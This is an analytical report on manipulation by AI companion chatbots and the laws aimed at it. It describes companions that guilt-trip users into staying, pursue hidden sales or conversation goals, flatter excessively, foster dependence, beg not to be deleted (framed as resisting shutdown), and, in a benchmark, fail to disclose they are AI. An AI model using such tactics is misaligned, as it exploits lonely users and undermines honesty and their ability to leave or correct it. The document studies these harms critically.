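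The last approach is to consider only the user, not the source. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) proposes a definition that doesn't require intent, because its purpose is to detect and reduce manipulation. The paper concedes that this definition may be too broad, since it covers stories that play on the emotions and jokes that create a false belief to set up the punchline. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, similarly argue that a robot can deceive people without anyone intending it, and that this is wrong when it harms them or society.

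Harm is hard to establish, though. Carroll and colleagues consider one definition under which an action harms someone who would have been better off without it. To apply it, researchers have to estimate how the user would have changed anyway, and the same problem makes the studies of loneliness hard to interpret. Hiddenness is also difficult to measure. If researchers ask people whether a chatbot was trying to change their behaviour, the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

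The right test for manipulation depends on what it will be used for. A court deciding whether to punish a company needs to know what its staff intended or ignored, but a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know only that it sends guilt-laden messages to lonely people and that training rewarded those messages. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) takes a similarly broad view, in which AI manipulation can come from developers' intentions, a badly specified objective, personalisation that builds trust, or a design meant to keep users engaged.

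### Three cases

The table applies the tests to three things a companion might do. The question of intention is left aside, on the assumption that the company planned each behaviour or that training rewarded it for its effect.

| Case | Hidden influence? | Faulty belief, desire or emotion? | Exploited weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | Only if its purpose is hidden | Yes | Yes, most clearly with attached users |
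| An undisclosed goal for the conversation | Yes | Depends on the goal | Depends on the goal |
| A warm tone that the user likes | Usually not | Only if it creates false beliefs | Only if it targets a weakness |

An AI companion that makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye is acting much like Hansel when he sulks. Hansel does want Chinese food, though, whereas there is no good evidence that a companion needs anyone to stay. The user's guilt therefore rests on something false, as well as weighing too heavily in her decision. Under the hidden-influence test, the plea itself is too obvious to count as manipulation, but its purpose may be hidden. A user who thinks she is comforting someone may in fact be adding to a company's usage figures. She would then be mistaken about the plea's purpose, as the smoker was about why the picture was on the packet.

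The plea may also fail to affect the user's decision. Susser and colleagues count someone as a victim of manipulation only if the influence affected her decision. Otherwise, they call it a manipulative practice, meaning a strategy one should expect to result in manipulation. In the experiments on goodbyes, guilt did not explain why people kept typing, so some of the pleas may have been manipulative practices without manipulating anyone.

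The results are reversed for Day, the companion with a secret plan for each user. The researchers deliberately hid its influence, so it clearly counts as manipulation under the first test. Their harmless purpose doesn't change that, just as it didn't for the friends who posted the articles. Under Noggle's test, the answer depends on what the plan made people think or feel. A question about someone's coffee habit need not lead her astray, but "I'm invested now" may have given one man a false idea of why Day kept asking.

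A sales goal would be a much clearer case of manipulation for Noggle. Another of his characters, Jack, wants to spend the holidays with his own family, so he reminds his partner Jill that she might lose her job, to make her too anxious to argue. If the night-shift nurse Maya mentions the premium plan whenever a user sounds lonely, she uses a painful feeling in the same way, since loneliness is a poor guide to whether the plan is worth its price.

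Some unspoken goals are acceptable. A therapist doesn't announce the aim of each question, but the client knows she is being treated for her own benefit. Day's users had no such understanding.

A warm tone is most like dressing up for a date. It creates an impression without giving much evidence for it, and hardly anyone minds. But in the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, warmth also made people more likely to think that a chatbot without a memory remembered them. Under Noggle's test, a company that used warmth to produce that belief would be manipulating its users. If a company made its companion warmer only in the week before a lonely user's subscription renewed, that would probably count as manipulation under all three tests, because the user would be deciding under the influence of a change they didn't know about.

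The verdicts differ because Susser and colleagues care most about whether a person knows why she is acting, while Noggle cares about how good her reasons are. Someone can have good reasons that another person secretly arranged, or bad reasons that she is fully aware of. Some philosophers have therefore given up on a single definition. The encyclopedia cites Anne Barnhill's advice to identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether that feature is wrong. This approach works well for companions because a company can't answer the complaint that its chatbot fakes distress by pointing out that users can see the distress.

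### Knowing it is a machine and mistaking its loyalty

A companion can mislead a user about what it is, for instance by claiming to have feelings or a childhood, or about whose interests it serves. These two kinds of deception are easy to confuse.

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, draws a similar distinction between a robot that signals a state it lacks and one that conceals a state it has. He argues that the first is usually not deception. Nobody can look inside another mind, so people judge even a partner's love by how the partner behaves. If a robot consistently behaves in all the ways that a friend does, people are entitled to treat the friendship as genuine. This is a claim about evidence, and Danaher leaves open what feelings ultimately are.

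His argument is weaker for language models than for the robots he had in mind. A model learns to write "I missed you" from text by people who had missed someone, so it can produce the sentence whether or not it has any state resembling that feeling. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call the impression of feeling that such text creates "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

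Danaher is much more worried about concealment. He gives the example of a robot that turns its eyes away from someone while a hidden camera keeps recording, which he calls betrayal. He recommends asking of any robot whose motives its signals really serve. He names this the Cyrano de Bergerac question, after Rostand's play, in which Roxane falls in love with whoever wrote her letters, believing it was Christian when it was Cyrano.

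People can know that they are using a machine and still be misled about its aims. Drivers don't think that a satnav has feelings, for example, but they do assume that it picks the best route for them. If restaurants paid the maker to send cars past their doors, that assumption would be false, and a notice saying "You are talking to an AI" would not correct it.

Users of AI companions can make the same mistake, and their conversations give them little chance to discover it. Danaher suggests that a robot may be a false friend if it shows affection but at other times acts against its user's interests. This rule is sensible but hard for users to apply, because they see only the companion's replies, and consistent kindness in a chat is weak evidence that the companion serves their interests.

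A false belief about a chatbot's loyalty will often do more harm than a false belief about its feelings. Suppose a widower is thinking of joining a bowls club on Sundays, and his companion chatbot says it would only tire him out. If he wrongly assumes the chatbot is on his side, he may stay at home on advice that served somebody else, even though he knows it is software. He may waste some sympathy on a chatbot that really is there for his benefit if he believes it has feelings. Mistakes about what a chatbot is can still be disastrous, as they were when Thongbue Wongbandue set out to meet one.

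### The case for letting people choose

These concerns don't rule out AI companions for adults. People pay to see films that make them cry and magicians who perform illusions. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, uses stage magic to examine whether talking machines and computer games deceive people or only create illusions. People who buy tickets to a magic show have agreed to watch tricks, so they can't complain that the magic isn't real. Someone who chooses a character, names it and asks it to be jealous has likewise agreed to a fiction and helped create it.

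Human relationships also involve manipulation, and it would be odd to hold a chatbot to a standard that no person could meet. The encyclopedia discusses an argument by the philosopher Sarah Buss that manipulation and deception are pervasive in human life and often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is courtship, in which people hide their faults, pretend to be less interested than they are and try to seem mysterious. Buss adds that a manipulated person still makes her own choice. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that mild manipulation helps people get along, for instance when someone soothes a nervous guest without saying so.

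Companions also provide real comfort. In experiments, talking to them has temporarily relieved loneliness, and some users credit a companion with stopping them from thinking about suicide. If a bereaved woman sleeps better after talking to a character she knows is invented, the sleep is no less good for her. A critic who says she has been duped should be able to explain what she is wrong about.

In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) accept much of this. They set minimum requirements for relationships with AI assistants and otherwise leave people to decide what sort of relationship they want, if any.

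### Why consent may not be enough

The choice can change the person who made it. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) begins with a blogger who unintentionally fell in love with a chatbot character after hours of conversation and described being "emotionally hijacked". Preferences can also change less dramatically, as they did for the ChatGPT users who became more inclined to confide in an AI.

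An invented example shows why this matters for consent. A man would rate an evening with friends at 8 out of 10 and an evening with an AI companion at 5. After a year of evenings with the companion, he would rate an evening with friends at 4 and one with the companion at 7. By his new ratings he is spending his time well, but by his old ratings he has given up an 8 for a 5. A company that tracks satisfaction would see a rise from 5 to 7 and count it as an improvement.

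Friends and spouses change people's tastes too, so a change is suspect only if the person would reject it on learning how it came about. For example, a man could reasonably object if he discovered that he lost interest in his friends because the companion kept hinting that they didn't understand him. He would have much less reason to object, or none, if he had slowly noticed that his friends were dull.

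A second weakness in the appeal to consent is that users know less than the company. Manzini and colleagues summarise the usual view in medical ethics, which is that valid consent requires the capacity to decide, freedom from control by others and enough information. A new user can't foresee what she will tell a companion in two years, while the company may have records of millions of similar conversations and know which replies bring people back.

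A companion also has less to lose than its user. A friend who relies on guilt risks an angry scene, and he loses the friendship if he does it too often. A companion has no feelings to hurt, so, as Manzini and colleagues point out, users can't restrain it with disappointment, anger or a loss of respect. This is the best answer to Buss, since courtship is tolerable partly because both people are vulnerable and both can use the same tactics.

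Finally, the company can rewrite the fiction at any time. A theatre audience knows roughly what it has agreed to and when the show will end, but Replika's users had agreed to a particular character, which the company changed overnight in 2023. A company could also raise the price, add a sales goal to the system prompt or make the character more possessive. Consent to the first version doesn't cover later ones, and a user who has become attached will find them hard to refuse.

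These replies show that the defence of companions depends on conditions, but they do not refute it. It is strongest for someone who has picked a character with a fixed and known purpose, can leave without a struggle and has other people to talk to.

### Socioaffective alignment

Kirk, who also led the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots, and her co-authors propose a broader standard called "socioaffective alignment". Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want or what is right, usually by specifying a goal and then checking how well the system meets it. This method treats people's preferences as stable and as existing before they use the system. Kirk and colleagues argue that a close relationship with an AI changes what users want and how they judge the AI, so neither the goal nor the check stays fixed. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with human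 goals while accounting for this mutual influence.

Kirk and colleagues want to prevent "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a system earns its reward in a way that defeats the purpose, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it has more to clean up. In social reward hacking, an AI uses social and emotional cues to change what users want or perceive, which gets it longer conversations, more disclosure or better ratings but harms users' long-term well-being. Kirk and colleagues think this may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it, because people can guard against a threat they recognise.

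This view also connects companions to corrigibility, an older idea in AI safety that people should be able to modify a system or shut it down without resistance. According to Kirk and colleagues, a companion violates this principle when it uses emotional tactics to discourage users from ending the relationship. A companion that begs a user not to delete the app is resisting shutdown, even if it has no wish to survive and is only imitating a romance novel.

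Kirk and colleagues base their standard on a psychological theory that people need competence, autonomy and close relationships with others. Each need leads to a dilemma. A companion can please a user today or challenge him for the sake of what he will want later. They quote Replika's chief executive asking how anyone could fail to love something that "never criticises you". A companion that helps someone decide may also make the decision less his own. And a companion that relieves loneliness may make its user less patient with other people, because they argue back.

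This approach identifies what can go wrong better than asking whether users are satisfied, but it does not yet provide a standard for judging whether a chatbot is acceptable. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to distinguish legitimate changes in preference from undue influence, which is the distinction that matters most. They call for long-term studies of real users and for ways to warn people about relationship patterns they would not endorse if they knew about them.

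Judging influence by a user's long-term good is open to the charge of paternalism, because someone has to decide what that good is, and in practice that is likely to be the company. Kirk and colleagues mention "friction by design", which means making it harder to rely on the AI so that people keep their own skills. A housebound woman with no family nearby may not want that friction. She may have thought carefully and decided that an evening with her AI companion is the best option she has.

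A benevolent aim doesn't stop an influence from being manipulative either. The encyclopedia cites Massimo Renzo's argument that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal still imposes his will, because he doesn't leave you free to decide whether and how to pursue it. It also describes Sarah Skwire's complaint that experts may call other people's choices manipulated because the experts find those choices irrational. Many people find it irrational to love a chatbot, so users of companions have reason to be wary of such experts.

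Kirk and colleagues partly anticipate this by suggesting that a system encourage change through evidence and sound argument, and only if the user wants it to. Manzini and colleagues also reject the idea that everyone should use an assistant for self-improvement.

The objection has much more force against pressuring users to leave a conversation than against removing pressure to stay, so removing pressure needs much less justification. A company that stops its companion from pleading takes nothing away from a user who wants to stay. But if the companion ends a conversation because he ought to be out with friends on a Saturday night, it overrules him, and if it does so by pretending to be tired, it also manipulates him.

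Some cases remain difficult even then. Suppose that in January a man asks his companion to hold him to an hour a day, and in June he tells it to forget the limit. Six months with the companion may have produced the second request, but the first may have been a New Year's resolution he never much believed in. An honest companion could remind him what he asked for and why, and then do as he says. He would have more reason to trust the reminder if the company earned nothing extra when he stayed longer.

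## Disclosure, design limits and law

Lawmakers have mostly avoided defining manipulation. The first version of a 2025 California bill would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025). The version that reached Governor Gavin Newsom listed particular harms instead, and he vetoed it. In September 2026 he signed a law that lists things a chatbot may not do with a child, such as expressing romantic interest. Companies can follow a list more easily than an abstract definition, but they can also find tactics it leaves out. Most American rules on such tactics protect only minors, although nearly all the experiments on AI companions have studied adults.

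### Telling users they are talking to AI

A notice that the user is talking to an AI corrects the belief that a person is writing the replies. The main rules differ in who must see the notice and when.

| Rule | Who must get a notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Anyone, if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human | Not specified |
| New York's 2025 law | Every user of an AI companion | At the start, though once a day is enough, and every three hours |
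| EU AI Act | Anyone, unless it is obvious that they are dealing with AI | By the first interaction |
| China's 2026 measures | Every user | During use, with a pop-up if the user shows signs of dependence |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) also requires a notice for every user the company knows to be a minor. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025) notes that the law doesn't explain how to apply the reasonable-person test, so companies that fear lawsuits may notify all users.

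New York's rule, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), is simpler but may cover fewer products. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a conversation about personal matters. It excludes systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The definition may well leave out ChatGPT, even though most people who turn to a chatbot for comfort seem to use general assistants like ChatGPT.

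A notice that a chatbot is AI could help someone like Thongbue Wongbandue, who set out to meet a chatbot because he thought it was a woman. But participants in the main experiments already knew they were talking to AI. Day's users knew this, yet half did not report sensing an agenda. Cheng and colleagues came closest to testing a notice, and their AI label lowered people's trust in advice but did not reduce its influence on them.

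A company could therefore follow every rule in the table and still run Maya, the night-shift nurse, with a hidden instruction to mention the premium plan whenever a user sounds lonely. The user would know that Maya is software but not that the company uses her to sell the plan.

These rules also govern what the company displays, which is different from what the chatbot replies. In the RealityTest benchmark, models playing a role did not reliably disclose that they were AI, even when people asked directly. SB 243 does not require a chatbot to answer truthfully when an adult asks whether it is AI.

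### Disclosing commercial aims

The Californian and New York laws on companions do not require a company to tell adults that it profits when they keep using the app, what the system prompt contains or what the training rewarded. California's new Adam's Law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), comes closest with a rule on advertising to children. From July 2027, companies must label any advertisement they show a child and may not target it using personal information from the child's chats. They may still use an interest in goods that the child expresses in the same session. If a 15-year-old types that she wants new running shoes, the app can show her a labelled advertisement for shoes, but it can't choose an advertisement because she said she has no friends.

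The evidence for disclosing a chatbot's aims is better than the evidence for disclosing that it is AI. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, warnings that named a manipulative tactic and its possible purpose greatly reduced the chatbot's influence, although the researchers could base the warnings on the chatbot's own plan. Nobody has tested translucent design, which would show a chatbot's goals to users who ask.

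A company that had to disclose its aims could describe them vaguely, with a statement such as "We want you to enjoy your conversations", which would be true of nearly every companion app. A more useful notice would state whether the company rewards its model for longer chats or return visits, and an outside auditor could check this claim against the training records.

### Break reminders and time limits

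Some laws require chatbots to interrupt long sessions with reminders. New York requires a reminder every three hours that the user is not communicating with a human. This applies to all users, but the reminder doesn't have to suggest a break. California's SB 243 requires a reminder to take a break every three hours, but only for known minors. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that China requires reminders after two hours of continuous use.

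None of the companion studies described so far tested a break reminder. Few people will see one, because the interval is three hours and the Character.AI users in Zhang and colleagues' survey averaged roughly half an hour a day. Those who do see one are very heavy users, and some of them may be like the people on Reddit who kept deleting an app and reinstalling it. A reminder seems unlikely to stop people who return even after deleting the app.

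Reminders could also distress users. A message every few hours that a companion isn't human may not help a widower who talks to it because he has nobody else. Neither this harm nor the benefit of reminders has been tested. SB 243 combines two messages in one reminder, that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break, so even good data from companies would not show which message had an effect. Researchers could randomly assign users to one message, the other or neither, then record their mood and how long they kept using the chatbot.

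Simpler changes, such as showing timestamps, might help people keep track of time. Hengesbach and Winters found that Character.AI's interface left them out, unlike ordinary messaging apps.

Adam's Law also requires usage reminders and time limits for children. By default, a child may chat for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change this. If the limits work as intended, they will reduce time on the app, but a teenager can open a different app, and nobody has tested whether limits make teenagers less dependent or less lonely.

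The new law may also leave a six-month gap in California's protections for minors, unless another law covers it. It deletes SB 243's special duties towards them, including the three-hour reminder, probably from 1 January 2027, because most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. Its own protections start on 1 July 2027.

### Bans on tactics that prolong use

Some of the newest rules apply to what chatbots say. New York's *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers nearly any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation, including the general assistants that the state's earlier law may miss. The table compares it with Adam's Law, which requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent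 each behaviour.

| Behaviour towards a minor | California, from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be human or to have feelings | Banned | Banned, even for a fictional character |
| Pleading with the user to stay | Bans discouraging breaks or urging frequent returns | Bans emotional appeals |
| Pressing the user to spend | Banned if the purchase seems necessary to keep the relationship | Not listed separately |
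| Flattery | Banned if out of proportion to the context | Banned, along with sycophancy |
| Acting as a friend or partner | Bans romance and claims of a special bond | Bans any personal relationship |
| Using what the user said before | Off by default, but a parent can allow it | Bans using personal matters from earlier sessions |

A chatbot that says "Please don't leave, I need you!" would clearly break both laws. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is harder to classify, because it isn't obviously an emotional appeal and New York bans outputs that optimise engagement only if they override the chatbot's safety guardrails. California could argue that the line discourages a child from taking a break. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, it kept people far longer than pleading did. If regulators don't accept California's possible argument, companies would have a reason to drop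 the pleas and keep the tactic that works best.

The rules on flattery have a similar weakness. An earlier draft of California's law defined sycophancy as validating what users want for the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026). The final law bans "excessive praise or flattery" instead. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove why a chatbot flattered someone, but a chatbot can agree with a boy that all his friends are against him without praising him. New York's wording covers this kind of agreement, which made people less willing to repair a relationship in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

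Adults in both states have much less protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* describes a July 2025 version of the bill, which would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Both rules would have covered users of every age, but the final law contains neither.

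The EU and China do protect adults. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies even if the distortion is only an effect of the technique and not its objective, so a regulator need not prove that a company planned it. But the technique must impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban might cover a companion that talked a depressed man out of seeing his doctor, but probably not a plea that keeps someone typing for another 42 seconds.

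China's rules come closest to regulating the aims of a companion service. *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, says that companies may not design services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. They also may not generate content that panders excessively to users or damages their real relationships. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the draft rules required an easy exit and barred companies from obstructing users who wanted to end a session.

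No study has compared users before and after one of these bans. The farewell experiments suggest that banning pleas and hooks would let people leave sooner, since those who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no further messages. No one knows whether leaving sooner would make them happier, but letting people go when they have said they want to has little downside.

### Crisis procedures

Crisis procedures are meant to prevent replies that encourage suicide or ignore signs of it. SB 243 bars companies from running a companion unless they publish a protocol that includes referring suicidal users to a crisis service. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal remarks and refer the user to help. Both requirements apply to adults as well as children.

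In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots often failed to discourage self-harm or point to outside help. The need for referrals is clear, but it is less clear that they save lives. From July 2027, SB 243 requires companies to report how many referrals they made in the previous year. A higher total could mean that more users were in danger or that the software had become more sensitive, and it will not show whether anyone called the phone number provided.

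Adam's Law adds a requirement for when a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The company must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that could put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents, but the text of the law lets them provide the crisis line connection instead.

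Suppose 1,000 of a million teenage users are in danger in a given week, and software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of alerts would be correct. If every alert went to a parent, thousands of teenagers would learn that a dark joke or a sad poem gets reported, and some would stop confiding. A stricter threshold for alerts would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the teenagers in danger.

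New York's new law could make it harder to detect suicide risk in minors. It bans using what a minor said about their mental health more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session, with no exception for safety. A chatbot might therefore have to ignore a suicidal message that a minor sent the day before. California's definition of memory exempts information that a company needs to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, which may resolve the problem.

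### Restrictions on AI therapy

Illinois's 2025 law, the best-known restriction on AI therapy, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Professionals may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or make treatment decisions on its own.

Therabot relieved depression in a trial where clinicians read every message, but Illinois law appears to forbid that kind of service because software conducts the therapy. A general assistant that never calls itself a therapist can still discuss a user's depression. In the pilot by Kuta and colleagues, ChatGPT did about as well as a purpose-built therapy app, so the law may affect what companies call their products more than what people use them for. No published study has tested whether people in Illinois are now safer, or whether some of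 them go without help.

Adam's Law requires companies to prevent chatbots from diagnosing or treating children. It exempts products built for that purpose if the US Food and Drug Administration regulates them as medical devices and federal health-privacy law covers them. This exemption could allow chatbots supported by evidence. Hengesbach and Winters propose a narrower rule for users of all ages, which would ban chatbots that can misrepresent their licences, experience or privacy protections. That would stop the clearest deceptions without deciding whether software can ever treat people.

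### Age limits and age checks

Age limits are meant to keep children out of relationships they may be less able to judge or leave. China bans AI romantic partners and virtual relatives for minors (Sixth Tone, *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*, 2026). Character.AI voluntarily ended open-ended chats for minors, but during its bankruptcy 40 attorneys general warned that a buyer could reverse this and that the measures were incomplete (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

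To apply a rule for children, a company has to know which users are children. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million, partly because the app had no working age check. New York will not let companies offer the listed features to any user until they have established that the user is an adult, and the user's word is not enough. Companies must offer more than one way to check. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that at least one must not depend on government identification. Companies may also use a method that keeps the user anonymous to them, and they must delete the information straight after the check.

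These safeguards reduce the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it. A man who wants to tell a companion about an affair may first have to show a company his face or an identity document. Users have good reason to be wary of promises to delete this data, because Character.AI kept chats that its characters had said were confidential.

In California, a company can rely on age information from the phone's operating system or app store, or skip the check and give every user the protections meant for children. Skipping the check protects privacy best, and it would also shield adults from chatbots' pleas to stay in the conversation. But adults could not have a romantic companion and would have to stop after two hours, unless the company learned their age.

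There is no good evidence yet on how many teenagers get past these checks or what those who are blocked do instead. A child who loses access to a regulated app might spend more time with friends, borrow an older brother's account, or switch to an app whose owner ignores the law.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would target the conflict of interest behind all these tactics. Trustees and lawyers must put a client's interests ahead of their own, and the American legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed similar duties for companies that hold intimate information about their users. Such a duty would bar companies from training companions to exploit loneliness, whichever tactic the training produced. A chatbot's "One more thing" would be as unlawful as a guilt trip if the company used it to keep people from leaving when they wanted to.

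None of the American companion laws described here creates this duty of loyalty. China's ban on making dependence a goal of the service resembles part of it, but does not require companies to act in the user's interest. The main difficulty is deciding what a loyal company should do when a user's wishes and welfare differ. A judge can tell that a lawyer who secretly worked for the other side was disloyal, but would find it much harder to say whether a loyal companion should encourage a housebound woman to spend fewer evenings with it. A modest version of the duty could avoid that question by forbidding companies to reward models for longer chats or to use the companion's affection to sell things.

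No company is known to have run a companion under a legal duty of loyalty, so the duty's effects cannot yet be tested. It would also be hard to enforce unless regulators could see training rewards and system prompts. Adam's Law gives auditors access to the documents they reasonably need to check compliance, but the first audits of existing chatbots are not due until January 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and this exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps.

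### Lawsuits and regulators

Families have sued companion companies under existing law. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's owner, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the company's chatbots drew him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. A federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbots contributed to Setzer's death.

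Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal plans and gave him information about methods. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. Adam's Law is named after him, and a California State Senate press release states that he died "after coaching by ChatGPT", which is the family's allegation, not a court's finding.

State governments have brought similar claims under consumer-protection law. Kentucky sued Character.AI's owner and founders in January 2026, alleging that the company marketed the app as safe for young users while exposing them to sexual content and manipulation. The state asked for $2,000 per wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). On 14 October 2026 eight states, including Arizona and Iowa, filed separate suits against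 OpenAI. They allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and Calvert expects other plaintiffs to copy that case (*Why Regulate Chatbots?*, 2026).

In *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, Zweifel-Keegan explains that the eight cases accuse OpenAI of unfair and deceptive practices, such as marketing its products as safe. This approach addresses hidden agendas better than a notice does. If a company advertises a companion that cares about its users while its internal documents discuss keeping them online, a court can compare the two. The approach also protects adults and doesn't depend on a list of banned phrases. But cases like these take years, and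 so far they consist of allegations.

The US Federal Trade Commission has similar powers over unfair and deceptive practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the owner of Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement with companions and how they test for harm to children. The inquiry collects information and does not accuse any company of breaking the law. The answers could matter a great deal because outsiders have almost no other way to learn what companies measure.

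### Company safeguards and benchmarks

OpenAI responded to the eight states by citing its parental controls, break reminders and age-specific protections. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features with stricter guardrails. A company can introduce such measures faster than a legislature can pass a law, and can fit them to its product, but it can also withdraw them. OpenAI's statement includes no figures on whether the measures work.

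Benchmarks let outsiders partly check how well companies' models keep boundaries. The ones described earlier show large differences between companies, and a steep fall in failures by xAI's models within two years. These results suggest that companies can control this behaviour.

Before releasing a new companion, a company that serves children must, under Adam's Law, assess its risks and cite the public benchmarks it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, it must explain why it ran no other tests. This is sensible because developers can train a model to do well on a known test. Most benchmarks also use simulated users over a few exchanges, whereas the harm in the chat logs built up over hundreds of messages. A company could learn more by giving some of its real users a version with firmer boundaries and comparing how they and other users are doing months later.

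### Free speech and the loss of support

Rules about what a chatbot may say raise free-speech questions. In Garcia's case, the judge declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, and the case settled without resolving the question. A December 2025 federal order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws on free-speech and commerce grounds, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, while Congress has done little to regulate it.

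New York's list looks especially open to a free-speech challenge. It bans outputs that suggest to a minor that the chatbot is a fictional character who is human or alive, which would apparently stop a 16-year-old from rehearsing a scene with a chatbot playing Juliet. It also bans answers framed as the chatbot's personal opinions, which could cover a view on which of two poems is better. California's ban on making a child pay to keep a relationship is easier to defend because it resembles ordinary regulation of sales. Requiring a notice that a chatbot is AI is easier still to defend, because the notice is factual and doesn't prevent anyone from saying anything. The rules most likely to survive a free-speech challenge are often those that do the least about a chatbot's hidden aims.

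Strict rules can also take support away from people who rely on it. Before China's measures took effect in July 2026, ByteDance announced that it would close the Doubao chatbot feature that let users design their own personas. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) reports that ByteDance directed users to a separate companion app and that Alibaba issued a similar notice. Some of those users had presumably grown attached to their characters, as Replika's users had before its 2023 changes. The rules did not require companies to remove companions, but closing a feature was evidently easier than making it comply.

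Time limits can do the same on a smaller scale. Adam's Law sets a default one-hour limit, with no exception for a teenager who is in the middle of telling a chatbot about something serious. An app could warn her ten minutes before the end, offer to connect her to a person, and save the conversation so she can show it to someone she trusts.
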